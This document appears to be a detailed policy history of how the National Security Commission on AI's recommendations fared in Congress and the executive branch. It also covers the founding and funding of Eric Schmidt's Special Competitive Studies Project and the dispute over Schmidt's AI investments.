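The NDAA for fiscal 2022 was the first that Congress wrote after the final report came out. Stefanik and Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on military technology, offered 11 amendments based on the commission's work. The House Armed Services Committee adopted them by voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security Clear Key Committee*. One would have created a chief digital recruiting officer at the Pentagon. After the committee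 vote, the House and Senate still had to agree on a final text.

President Biden signed that text on 27 December 2021. *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes several measures that address the commission's complaints about skills and purchasing. The Pentagon had to set targets for its use of AI, make it easier for its branches to contract with AI companies, and teach generals and senior civilians about new technology. The government's personnel office had to create or update job categories for software and data staff.

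Section 247 of the act required the Secretary of Defense to review the recommendations in the commission's final report and say whether the Pentagon would carry out each one, with a plan if so and a justification if not. The Pentagon had to give Congress at least one report and one briefing in each of fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The requirement made the recommendations harder to ignore, but the Pentagon could comply by rejecting all of them, as long as it justified each rejection.

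The commission's proposed safeguards did less well. In November 2021 WIRED reported that Congress was considering two of them for the bill: the full-time officials for responsible AI, and formal assessments of the privacy and civil liberties risks of any AI system involving people in the United States. Neither is on Stanford HAI's list of provisions. A year later Congress passed a milder measure that told the White House budget office to consider the commission's advice on responsible AI when writing guidance for agencies.

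### Research money and the computing resource

In early 2020 the commissioners put federal requests for AI research outside defence at $973 million for that fiscal year. The CSIS figure of roughly $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025 means that spending more than tripled in five years, growing by about 28% a year. That is fast for a federal research programme, though some of the growth may be relabelling, because agencies decide which of their projects count as AI. The commission's plan required more than a thirtyfold rise by 2026, which would have taken spending well above the entire budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), about $9 billion.

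In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer adopted the commission's $32 billion figure in the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They called on Congress to reach that level "as soon as possible" rather than by 2026, and applied the money to AI "innovation", a looser category than research. Appropriators did not provide that level of funding.

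The defence half of the plan is harder to assess. The commissioners wanted Pentagon AI research to reach $8 billion a year by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but that figure covers buying drones as well as research, so it doesn't show whether the government met the target.

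The government followed the commission's proposed steps for the computing resource more closely than its proposed budget. In March 2020 the commission proposed a task force and a pilot. Congress created the task force through the National AI Initiative Act, and in January 2023 the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. That is over $400 million a year, compared with $30 million a year in the commission's cost table. The commissioners had either underestimated the cost or imagined something much smaller. NSF began a pilot in January 2024, using computing time from federal laboratories and donations from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. A bill to make the resource permanent stalled that year, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. In September 2025 NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre.

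The commission recommended a National Technology Foundation, a separate agency with $20 billion a year by 2026. The proposal led only to a new directorate within the National Science Foundation (NSF) to turn research into products. In the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress authorised about $20 billion over five years for the directorate, but then appropriated well under $1 billion a year.

### Talent, immigration and who was in charge

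The commissioners believed that AI would spread through the Pentagon only if someone close to the top was responsible for it. In March 2020 they recommended that the director of the Joint AI Center report to the Secretary of Defense. Congress instead required the director to report to the deputy secretary, one step lower. In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the centre would merge with the Pentagon's data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose head also reported to the deputy. In August 2025 her successor, Steve Feinberg, made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, which left the Pentagon's chief AI official further from the secretary than the commission had recommended or Congress had once required.

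In a related proposal, the commissioners called for a steering committee on emerging technology, led by the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior intelligence official. Congress permitted such a committee in the fiscal 2021 act but did not require one. It returned to the idea in the fiscal 2026 act, ordering the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. The order is one of nearly two dozen AI provisions in that law, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

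The government never built the Digital Service Academy that the commission recommended. In the fiscal 2023 NDAA, Congress created a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy", but despite its name this is a scholarship programme that pays the fees of students at ordinary universities, who then work for the Pentagon. The commission also recommended a Digital Corps, which would have given technologists already in government a career structure. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, launched a US Digital Corps in August 2021, but it offers two-year fellowships to people early in their careers.

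Immigration reform came closest to becoming law in February 2022, when the House passed a bill exempting foreigners with science and engineering doctorates from the limits on green cards. Negotiators left the exemption out of the CHIPS and Science Act that summer. Schmidt still called high-skilled immigration reform a high priority at a 2023 event, transcribed in *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank. In September 2025 Trump moved the other way, imposing a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route by which American companies hire skilled foreigners.

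No President created a technology council under the Vice President. Biden gave the White House science adviser a seat in the Cabinet but left the existing councils to share responsibility for technology. In January 2025 Trump assigned his AI plan jointly to the science adviser, the national security adviser and a new special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, which continued the shared responsibility the commissioners had complained about.

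### Chip subsidies and export controls

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022. It provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion in incentives for factories, along with a 25% tax credit. The commission had allotted $15 billion to manufacturing grants in its cost table, and this was the one large item on which Congress gave more than the commission had asked for. Critics later argued that Schmidt could profit from the law. TSMC, the Taiwanese company whose factories had worried Schmidt and Work, began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024 but kept its newest processes in Taiwan.

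Trump urged Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act, but his administration kept distributing its money on different terms. In August 2025, the administration converted grants to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. The commissioners had said in 2021 that they did not want a state-directed economy, and none of their chip proposals involved the government owning part of a manufacturer.

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) had asked Congress for controls on the equipment, coordinated with allies. Their list did not include a general ban on selling the chips, so the Biden administration went further than the commission's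 headline proposal. It also acted before the allies had agreed. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in the second half of 2023.

The two kinds of control have since diverged. Biden's officials tightened the chip rules in October 2023 to cover processors that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits. In December 2024 they added high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI processors, and in January 2025 they extended licensing requirements to most of the world. Trump's Commerce Department withdrew the worldwide system in May 2025. It had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, but by August it was allowing them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the department began reviewing applications to export such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

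This loosening applied to finished chips. The equipment controls, which the commissioners had asked for, held up better. A Chinese company that buys an H200 gains computing power but does not learn how to make one. The commissioners wanted to stay two generations ahead in manufacturing, so the sales only partly reverse their advice, though they had hardly expected Washington to take a share of the revenue from AI chips sold to China.

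### The plans of 2025 and 2026

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office and published his own AI Action Plan in July 2025. Much of it resembles the commission's recommendations. It supports the research computing resource, better public datasets, faster adoption of AI at the Pentagon, more research into testing AI systems, and stricter enforcement of export controls together with allies. The administration also kept the National Institute of Standards and Technology's new centre for evaluating AI models, but renamed it. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single AI platform, called the Genesis Mission, which has much in common with the infrastructure the commission had described.

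The Action Plan leaves out immigration, which the commissioners had treated as half of their talent strategy. It also contains nothing comparable to the annual doubling of research budgets they had recommended. The administration's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed to protect AI programmes while cutting NSF's overall budget by more than half, and Congress rejected most of the cut. Protecting the AI programmes alone would not have satisfied the commissioners, who had assumed that AI research depends on healthy universities and a supply of foreign students.

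The record on civil liberties is mixed. In April 2025 the White House budget office continued to require agencies to have chief AI officers and to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, meaning those that affect people's rights or safety. It presented these duties mainly as a way to speed up AI adoption, much as the commissioners had presented testing in 2021.

### How many were adopted

An estimate circulating online puts the share of the commission's recommendations implemented by December 2024 at about 20%. Its two references are the Stanford HAI summary, which covers a single law from December 2021 and gives no percentage, and a December 2024 report by a bipartisan House task force on AI, which contains the task force's own findings and 89 recommendations. The estimate may be about right, but nobody can check it without a list of the recommendations counted as implemented.

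*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, wrongly said that more than 190 laws had taken up the commission's recommendations that year. It cited WIRED, whose article gives the number as 19. Congress did not pass 190 laws in 2021; the defence act that Biden signed four days before the end of the year was that year's 81st law.

The commission's own count of 19 is better sourced. Its spokesperson, Tara Rigler, gave it to The Batch, and ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* reports it as "over 19". The 19 were in a law that Congress passed three months before the final report came out, so they came from the quarterly lists of 2020. The July 2020 list alone had 35 proposed actions. The 19 therefore shouldn't be divided by the more than 60 recommendations that GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* found in the final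 report, which would give about 32%.

In 2023 Schmidt gave a much higher figure, saying that "something like two-thirds" of the legislation his staff had drafted for Congress was now part of the NDAA. He was speaking off the cuff, and his staff had presumably drafted bills only for the proposals they thought Congress might pass. SCSP's promotional material is vaguer still. AI Today's *AI for National Prosperity* (2025), a magazine produced for the think tank's annual expo, says the final report "sent shockwaves" through Washington.

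None of these counts explains how it classifies a proposal that Congress adopted in part. For example, the commissioners wanted the director of the Joint AI Center to report directly to the secretary of defense. Congress had the director report to the deputy secretary instead, and WIRED lists the result among the commission's successes. A strict count would class the proposal as a failure, and since August 2025 a lenient one would too.

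The annual implementation scores for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, published by its successor project at FDD, show how much the rule matters. In October 2025, the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) rated about 35% of the commission's 82 original recommendations as fully implemented, another 34% as close to implementation and 17% as on track. The success rate is therefore 35%, 69% or 86%, depending on which categories one counts. FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025), published the same month, put it at three-quarters.

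The share of the cyber commission's recommendations rated fully implemented had fallen from 48% a year earlier, which means about ten had lost that rating. A law may remain in force while an administration closes the office the law created or lets its staff leave. A count of the AI commission's successes from 2021 would not show such reversals.

Of the twelve proposals in the table, three (25%) were fully adopted and five more were partly adopted, for a total of eight (67%). The table covers prominent proposals rather than a representative sample, and including dozens of small changes to hiring and training would probably raise the rate. The political scientist Jordan Tama studied 51 national security commissions. FDD reports from his work that commissions not prompted by a crisis usually have about 31% of their recommendations fully adopted, compared with about half for those the executive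 branch sets up after a crisis. The AI commission's record looks fairly ordinary, at least on large proposals.

### Did the commission cause it?

Congress's adoption of a recommendation is weak evidence of the commission's influence when other people wanted the same thing. The strongest evidence is a very small provision. In March 2020 the commissioners proposed that the standard aptitude exam for military recruits also test computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps a computer could carry out. They also proposed a course to teach personnel officers enough about AI to recruit specialists. Rigler named both subjects among the 19 recommendations that Congress enacted nine months later.

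The commission very probably put this subject on Congress's agenda. The ideas are so specific that coincidence is unlikely, and it is hard to think of another group that was lobbying Congress about the recruits' exam. The commission had also supplied draft text, and Schmidt's recollection suggests that Congress used a lot of it. Congress may not have copied these clauses word for word, however, since committee lawyers routinely rewrite what outsiders send them.

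The CHIPS and Science Act is very important, but the commission's part in it is doubtful. The commission's March 2020 proposals on chips dealt mainly with research funding, a national strategy and new sources of supply for chips used in AI. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced a bill for factory subsidies that June, with a companion in the House, and chip companies lobbied hard for it. Congress authorised the factory grants in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, before the commission's final report existed, so the draft legislation in that report cannot have been their source.

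Congress still had to provide the money. The commissioners argued for it in 2021. Their warning about dependence on Taiwan and the chip shortage then shutting car factories may each have persuaded some members. Congress would probably have passed the act in much the same form without the commission.

The National AI Initiative Act belongs somewhere in between. Tiedrich and colleagues noted that many of the AI provisions in the fiscal 2021 NDAA built on earlier bills from the same Congress. Senators had proposed a national AI initiative in May 2019, and the leaders of the House science committee introduced their version in March 2020, the month of the commission's first recommendations. The commissioners acknowledged that the White House had already proposed doubling AI research outside defence by 2022, but they wanted it doubled a year sooner. The phrase "National AI Research Resource", however,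 appears in both the commission's March proposals and the final law, although Stanford researchers were campaigning for a similar "national research cloud" that spring.

Sometimes two commissions claimed credit for much the same achievement. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department had set up a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the AI commission's concerns. The department had told Congress of its plan for the bureau in June 2019, five months before the commission's interim report. The Biden administration replaced the bureau with a different one in 2022. Representative Mike Gallagher, who had co-chaired the cyber commission, said at the 2023 event that his commission had created the new one.

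The cyber commission got 22 provisions into the fiscal 2021 NDAA, about as many as the AI commission. Mark Montgomery, the cyber commission's executive director, told FDD that the pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying, so members of Congress who needed material for the bill found his commission's drafts ready to use. The AI commission also had drafts ready in those months, and some of its success in 2020 may be due to the same lack of competition.

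Schmidt described another route at the 2023 event, in which people who work for a commission later go into government and become "your emissaries" there. He said that a company is likewise more likely to make a sale when it has placed one of its own people with the customer. Jason Matheny is the most important example. He was a commissioner and the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers had worked out in detail how controls on chip-making equipment might operate. He joined Biden's White House staff in March 2021, the month of the final report, and left to run the RAND Corporation in July 2022, three months before the Commerce Department issued the chip rules. Some credit for those rules could go to the commission, the Georgetown centre and Matheny, and some to the officials who finished them after he left.

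## 2021 and 2022: the founding of the Special Competitive Studies Project

Four days after the commission closed on 1 October 2021, Schmidt announced SCSP, a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that would recommend ways to keep the United States competitive as new technologies changed its security, economy and society. In the launch statement, SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), he recalled that federal agencies had helped pay for his graduate work in computer science. He said the government "cannot be a passive actor, but it needs help".

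Schmidt and Bajraktari gave their reasons for a second body in the preface to SCSP's first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022). They wrote that the commission had left "much unfinished business" because it had come to see that AI was only one of several strategically important technologies. SCSP would study the others as well.

### What carried over from the commission

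Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive. The commission's chief of staff, Michael Gable, became a vice president at SCSP, and its director of operations, Angela Ponmakha, became SCSP's chief of staff. Rigler continued to handle the press. The commission's general counsel, Michael Lueptow, became SCSP's legal director, and two of the commission's directors of legislative affairs eventually worked on government affairs at SCSP. In August 2026, SCSP's *Who We Are* still listed at least eleven people besides Bajraktari who had worked for the commission.

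Of the commissioners, only Schmidt and Work, the former chair and vice chair, joined SCSP's board. The executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not, so the board avoided the most obvious objection to the commission's membership. But Schmidt's own position became harder to separate from the work, because he now funded it as well as chairing it.

SCSP had no mandate from Congress. The defence act for fiscal 2022 required the Pentagon to respond to each of the commission's recommendations, but no official has to respond to SCSP's. SCSP also had no legal end date. In 2022 Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote of "the remainder of the project", which suggested that it would end, but it was still running in late 2026.

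The public-records duties ended too. EPIC had spent most of two years in court to open the commission's meetings and files, but neither of the laws it relied on covers a private think tank. A journalist can still ask an agency for the letters SCSP sends it, but cannot use either law to get drafts, minutes or emails from SCSP itself. Ponmakha and Gable knew these rules well but did not have to apply them at SCSP. Ponmakha's work at the commission had included ensuring compliance with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and Gable had once held the equivalent post at the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt also chaired.

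The founding board had five members. Work had been deputy secretary of defense under President Obama and stayed for the first months of the Trump administration. Michèle Flournoy had been Obama's under secretary of defense for policy. Two members came from the Republican side: Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser under Trump, and William "Mac" Thornberry, a former Texas congressman who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. Schmidt, the fifth member, was a prominent Democratic donor.

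The board had a fair balance between the parties, but that is weaker evidence of a range of opinion, because by 2021 leading figures in both parties agreed that China was the main rival. Schmidt was the only technologist on the board, and the other four members had all made their careers in defence or national security. No member came from a civil liberties group or a trade union.

### The Rockefeller model

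Schmidt and Bajraktari called the Special Studies Project of the 1950s a "nearly perfect model" for what they wanted to do. Nelson Rockefeller, then president of his family's charitable fund, started that project in 1956 to define the main problems facing the United States and the principles that should guide its policy. The fund paid for the project, and Rockefeller hired Henry Kissinger, a Harvard academic he had met the year before, to direct it.

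Rockefeller also recruited well-connected people, including two of his brothers, to sit on panels covering foreign policy, defence, the economy, education and democracy. Other members included the physicist Edward Teller, the magazine publisher Henry Luce and Dean Rusk, who later became secretary of state. Six panels published reports, which came out together in 1961 as *Prospect for America*. A seventh panel, on the moral basis of national purpose, never published its report.

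Kissinger's own panel, on military strategy, was the most successful. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, the project rushed out the panel's report, and the New York Times put it on the front page on 6 January 1958. The panel called for a large arms build-up and warned that the Soviet Union could take the lead within two years. Three days later, in his State of the Union address, President Eisenhower asked Congress for several of the same measures. The report can hardly have been his main reason, since it came out so soon before the speech and Sputnik had already put him under pressure to act.

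The forecast was wrong. By late 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. Schmidt and Bajraktari praised the project's clarity and hopeful tone but did not mention the error. SCSP copied the earlier project's private funding, panels and mix of members from government, business and universities.

Kissinger, who was 98 when SCSP began, was a personal link between the two. He and Schmidt had just written a book on AI with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. In the launch statement he compared 2021 with the moment when Rockefeller acted, and called for "deep analysis and urgent action". He also wrote the letter that opens the 2022 report. He lent the project his name and argued that the country needed it, but in his published remarks he treated the decision to start it as Schmidt's.

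### Legal form and money

SCSP is a tax-exempt charity. At its launch it described itself as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. A private foundation gets most of its money from one donor or family and must publish a tax return every year. Schmidt Sciences, which funds scientific research, says in its *FAQs* that it is a limited liability company owned by the same fund. SCSP probably has a similar arrangement, since its costs and its best-paid staff appear in the fund's returns.

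The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation reported spending $2,046,073 on SCSP in 2021, when SCSP existed for only the last three months of the year (*Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, 2022). Granted AI, a directory of grant-makers, gives a later figure of $13.4 million beside a list of activities that Intellispect, a similar directory, dates to 2022. So in its first full year, SCSP spent more than the $10 million Congress had originally given the commission for its whole life. This spending was about 7% of the fund's expenses.

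The totals below, from ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, are for the entire fund. Most of its money goes to science and education. The last three columns show what the fund paid SCSP's most senior managers, before benefits.

| Year | Fund's income | Fund's expenses | Bajraktari | Gable | Ponmakha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $412.2 million | $78.3 million | $176,125 | $160,966 | $82,197 |
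| 2022 | $126.5 million | $186.1 million | $579,500 | $407,000 | $362,700 |
| 2023 | $357.9 million | $374.7 million | $341,718 | $463,500 | $411,500 |
| 2024 | $406.8 million | $313.0 million | $0 | $418,971 | $371,658 |

The 2021 salaries cover only part of the year. Bajraktari's pay in 2022 was more than twice what a senior federal civil servant could earn, so people who left the commission for SCSP did not have to make a financial sacrifice. SCSP had about 30 full-time staff in 2023 and 52 by a more recent count.

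The zero for 2024 is odd because Bajraktari was still running SCSP and the return still named him as the fund's chief executive, though his pay from the fund had stopped in May 2023. He may have worked unpaid, or another organisation may have taken over his salary. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, a directory entry from May 2026, lists SCSP's parent as "The Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation". An operating foundation spends most of its money on its own programmes instead of giving it away, which would suit a think tank. But the entry also says that SCSP's money comes through the original fund, which was still paying Gable and Ponmakha in 2024. This is not enough evidence to show that SCSP's legal status has changed.

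The fund's income comes mainly from the Schmidts' gifts and from selling investments. Other donors have given it small sums. Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* records $65,000 from the New Venture Fund in 2022, and Granted AI records $2 million from Mastercard's charitable fund in 2023. Neither grant has a stated connection with SCSP. When Schmidt testified to a House committee in May 2023, he declared that SCSP had received no money from the federal government or foreign governments in the previous three years. His disclosure form, *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2023), covers only payments related to the subject of the hearing and does not cover payments from companies or private donors in the United States.

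In 2022 the fund also gave $200,000 to the Alliance of Democracies Foundation to support its summit in Copenhagen and SCSP's Global Emerging Technology Summit. SCSP gave a grant to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, for a project comparing countries' research in critical technologies.

Being a private foundation limits what SCSP can do in Congress. American tax law penalises private foundations that spend money on lobbying, with exceptions for nonpartisan research and for technical advice that a committee has requested in writing. Research can qualify even if it takes a side on a bill, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly. In its 2021 return the fund said it had not tried to influence legislation, and described SCSP as a project to "conduct an analysis and make recommendations". The distinction between making recommendations and lobbying is a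 fine one for SCSP, because its founders had spent the previous three years drafting legislation for Congress and had measured their success by how much of it passed.

### Six panels and a first report

SCSP divided its work among six panels, each with its own staff and outside advisers. The economy panel's advisers, named in SCSP's *Economy Interim Panel Report* (2022), included Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies the effects of AI on work, and Matt Pottinger, who had helped shape Trump's China policy as deputy national security adviser. Between October 2021 and August 2022 the panels met 26 times with more than 225 experts, and the staff held over 400 other conversations with people in government, business, universities and civil society.

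SCSP published *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* on 12 September 2022. Schmidt and Work presented it to reporters the same day at George Washington University's *Cyber Media Forum* (2022), four days before SCSP's first large summit. The report's agenda consisted of six "challenges" that the country had to meet, one for each panel.

| Panel | Challenge |
|---|---|
| Technology platforms | Create a national process for spotting promising breakthroughs and speeding them up |
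| Economy | Adopt a "techno-industrial strategy" that turns technical leads into economic power |
| Society | Govern AI in a way that deals with its risks, keeps public confidence and leaves room for innovation |
| Foreign policy | Rebuild American leadership abroad around technology |
| Defence | Prepare the armed forces for changes in how countries fight |
| Intelligence | Adapt the intelligence agencies to a competition based on data |

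*A Competitiveness Agenda*, the SCSP chapter that introduces them, treats the first three as the foundation for the rest. They also show how much the subject had widened. The commission had mostly asked how the government should develop, buy and use AI, while SCSP was asking how the country should choose technologies to support and then build industries around them. SCSP still expected companies and universities to do much of the work, but a national strategy for industry requires officials to pick priorities.

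The report is less specific than the commission's. The commission had given Congress a cost table and draft bills in 2021, while SCSP's first report gave members an agenda to discuss but much less that they could put straight into law. Schmidt and Bajraktari described the report as the "initial why and what", with some immediate steps for the government, and promised detailed action plans over the following year. The panels then published six interim reports, the third of which came from the economy panel in November 2022.

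SCSP grouped the technologies that would decide the contest under the letters ABC, for atoms, bits and cells. Bits are digital technology, including AI and the networks and chips it runs on. Atoms cover physical technology, such as new energy sources, and cells cover biotechnology. SCSP thought the digital wave was reaching its peak and that the next wave would come in physical technology and biotechnology, often with the help of AI. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and SCSP focused mostly on digital technology in 2023.

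The report also says technologists were calling this the start of "the most important century of all time for humanity". The phrase comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His argument depended on AI that could automate scientific research, and he warned that such systems might pursue aims of their own. SCSP used his words to describe the promise of new technology in general.

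### A world in which China wins

SCSP described what would happen if the United States lost the technology competition with China. Chinese companies would control the world's digital infrastructure and take most of the trillions of dollars that new technologies generate. American firms would lose their place in cloud computing, social media and internet search. China would dominate solar, wind and nuclear technology and threaten to withhold it from countries trying to cut their emissions. It would collect data through its networks, spread propaganda through its platforms, and be able to attack the power grids and ports of any country that opposes it. Governments that depend on Chinese technology, including some American allies, would start to side with Beijing. The American armed forces would lose their technological edge, and China would annex Taiwan.

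Parts of this were close to reality in 2022. China already made more than 80% of the world's solar panels and had sold 5G equipment to much of the world. Other parts depend on several further steps, and the least certain is that countries that buy Chinese technology will end up obeying China. India was TikTok's largest market outside China when Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their border in June 2020. Within weeks, the Indian government had banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. An app is much easier to give up than a telephone network or a power grid, so SCSP's worry about infrastructure is more convincing than its worry about platforms.

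The scenario is a worst case in which everything goes wrong at once, and SCSP did not say how likely it was. It shows what SCSP feared, but not how much the United States should spend to avoid that outcome, because China could, for example, succeed in batteries and fail in search engines. SCSP made such partial outcomes harder to see by treating the rivalry, the technologies and the fate of democracy as a single contest with "winners and losers". SCSP conceded in the preface that without a rival like China, many of the same technologies would be merely commercial matters or subjects for collaboration.

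### The 2030 deadline

According to SCSP's web page for *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, the United States had to improve its position by 2025 and act in key technologies by 2030 to keep its advantage. The report's introduction predicts that by the end of the decade "we will know" whether freedom or censorship will shape the world. The commission's ten-year estimate had been more careful, because it depended on current trends continuing.

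There are good reasons to think that early decisions matter. Countries keep telephone networks for many years after buying them. Manufacturers cut their costs as they gain experience, which makes it hard for latecomers to compete. New factories are also slow to build. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about four and a half years from announcement to production, and on that timetable a decision Congress made in 2022 would have its first results around 2027. China also had official targets within the period, including leading the world in AI by 2030, although a government's targets are weak evidence of what it will achieve.

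These reasons support acting early, but they don't establish one deadline for every technology. China was ahead in solar panels and 5G equipment before SCSP existed. In biotechnology and new forms of energy, the competition may not be settled by 2030. The lead can also shift more than once. American companies lost the memory chip market to Japanese companies in the 1980s, and the Japanese later lost it to South Korean companies.

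In March 2023 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in a project that SCSP helped to fund, reported that China led in 37 of 44 technologies, measured by its share of the most-cited research papers. This supports SCSP's view that the American lead was not safe. But good research does not always lead to good products, as advanced chips show, and research data from 2023 are weak evidence about whether the contest between the two countries would be decided by 2030.

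The prediction is also hard to check. Chip output and market shares are measurable, but nobody can establish in a particular year whether democracy has prevailed over autocracy. The year 2030 was a reasonable planning horizon, near enough to make officials act and far enough away for factories and laboratories to produce results. But SCSP had little more basis for forecasting that the contest would be decided by then than Kissinger's panel had for its two-year warning in 1958. In September 2026, SCSP's website still described the years to 2030 as "the critical window for shaping the future".

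## Eric Schmidt's investments and the conflict-of-interest dispute, 2019 to 2026

While Schmidt chaired the commission, he and funds connected to him invested in dozens of AI companies. The public did not learn how many until October 2022, a year after the commission closed and six weeks after SCSP published its first report. Reporters, campaign groups and a senator have since accused him of promoting policies that could make him money, and his representatives have replied that he followed the rules. Nobody has shown that he broke them, but they require little of outside advisers.

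### Disclosure and ethics rules

As a commissioner, Schmidt was a special government employee, which Task & Purpose defines as someone who performs temporary duties for the government, with or without pay. Special government employees can keep their outside jobs and investments. Most list their holdings on a confidential form for ethics officials, and only those at a senior pay level who work more than 60 days a year have to file a public one. EPIC requested Schmidt's form through its FOIA case, but the government withheld all 38 pages, according to Winters's *Playing Both Sides* (2022).

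It is a crime for a special government employee to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that affects his or her own finances. A contract with one company or a regulation for one industry is a particular matter, but a broad policy that affects many groups is not. A proposal to double the country's spending on AI research probably counts as broad policy, so Schmidt had much more freedom on the commission than he would have had on a panel that awarded contracts.

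An adviser with a conflict can sell the investment, stay out of the decision or seek a waiver, which is written permission to take part anyway. An official can grant one to a member of an advisory committee only after certifying that the government's need for that person outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can ask to see a waiver, but not the disclosure form. No waiver for Schmidt appears to have become public.

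None of this applies to SCSP, because the chair of a private think tank holds no government post. Tax law bars most business deals between a private foundation and its main donors, but a foundation may publish a proposal that would raise the value of a donor's shares. Schmidt also did not have to declare his own investments when he testified to a House committee in 2023.

### Investments in AI start-ups

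Javers (2022) searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding, for the CNBC investigation *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington*. He found that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while Schmidt chaired the commission. Schmidt made a handful directly, and most of the others came through venture capital firms that he and his family foundation had helped finance. Where Schmidt was one of many investors in a fund, its managers may have chosen the company without consulting him.

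One of the direct investments Javers named was in Beacon, a London company that uses AI to manage freight. Schmidt put money into its first funding round five months after joining the commission. The commission's proposals seem unlikely to have helped Beacon in particular. His investments as a whole matter more, because someone with stakes in dozens of AI companies gains when money flows into the whole sector.

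People close to Schmidt told Javers that he had disclosed his investments to the government in a confidential filing. The biography on the commission's website described his career at Google, his work on climate change and his philanthropy, but not his AI investments. Walter Shaub, a former director of the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, called the arrangement "absolutely a conflict of interest" and "technically legal". He said Schmidt could have told the public about the investments, released the whole filing, or stopped investing in AI while he was chair.

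Schmidt's spokesperson told Javers that Schmidt had "given full compliance on everything", and Javers found no sign that he had broken an ethics rule. When asked whether SCSP would disclose Schmidt's AI holdings, a person close to Schmidt replied that SCSP was a charity with "no relationship" to his personal investing. SCSP and his investments may well be legally separate and have separate accounts, but Schmidt chairs SCSP and pays for it. Javers also noted that Thornberry, who had appointed Schmidt to the commission while serving in Congress, had since joined SCSP's board.

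The often-repeated count of at least 57 AI companies comes from a Bloomberg investigation published on 8 September 2023 and carried two days later by Singapore's Business Times as *Google's former CEO is leveraging his US$27 billion fortune* (2023). According to PYMNTS's summary, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, these were start-ups backed by Schmidt's venture funds or by other funds in which he had a stake, and seven of them had won government contracts or support. The figures do not show his holdings growing from Javers's 50 to Bloomberg's 57, because Bloomberg counted companies and Javers counted investments during Schmidt's time as chair.

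In 2023 the Bull Moose Project, a right-wing campaign group, made a more specific allegation. *Eric Schmidt Inc* used tax records, business documents and financial disclosures to map Schmidt's connections. Fox News reported one of its findings, that the commission's final report had praised Covariant, a robotics start-up, as one of the companies that could "win the market" for industrial robot software. Radical Ventures, a fund in which Schmidt had invested, owned part of Covariant. This is a rare case of the commissioners recommending, or at least advertising, a company in which their chair had an interest, but it was a passing mention in a 756-page report and Schmidt's interest was indirect. His spokesman declined to comment, and a source close to him dismissed the group's work with an obscenity.

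### Senator Warren's letter

On 31 October 2022, a week after CNBC's story, the news site Protocol reported that Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm Schmidt co-founded, had backed companies that won federal contracts while he chaired the commission and the Defense Innovation Board. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, raised both stories in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on 13 December. Warren (2022) wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" because he and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies and the commission wanted more federal spending on AI.

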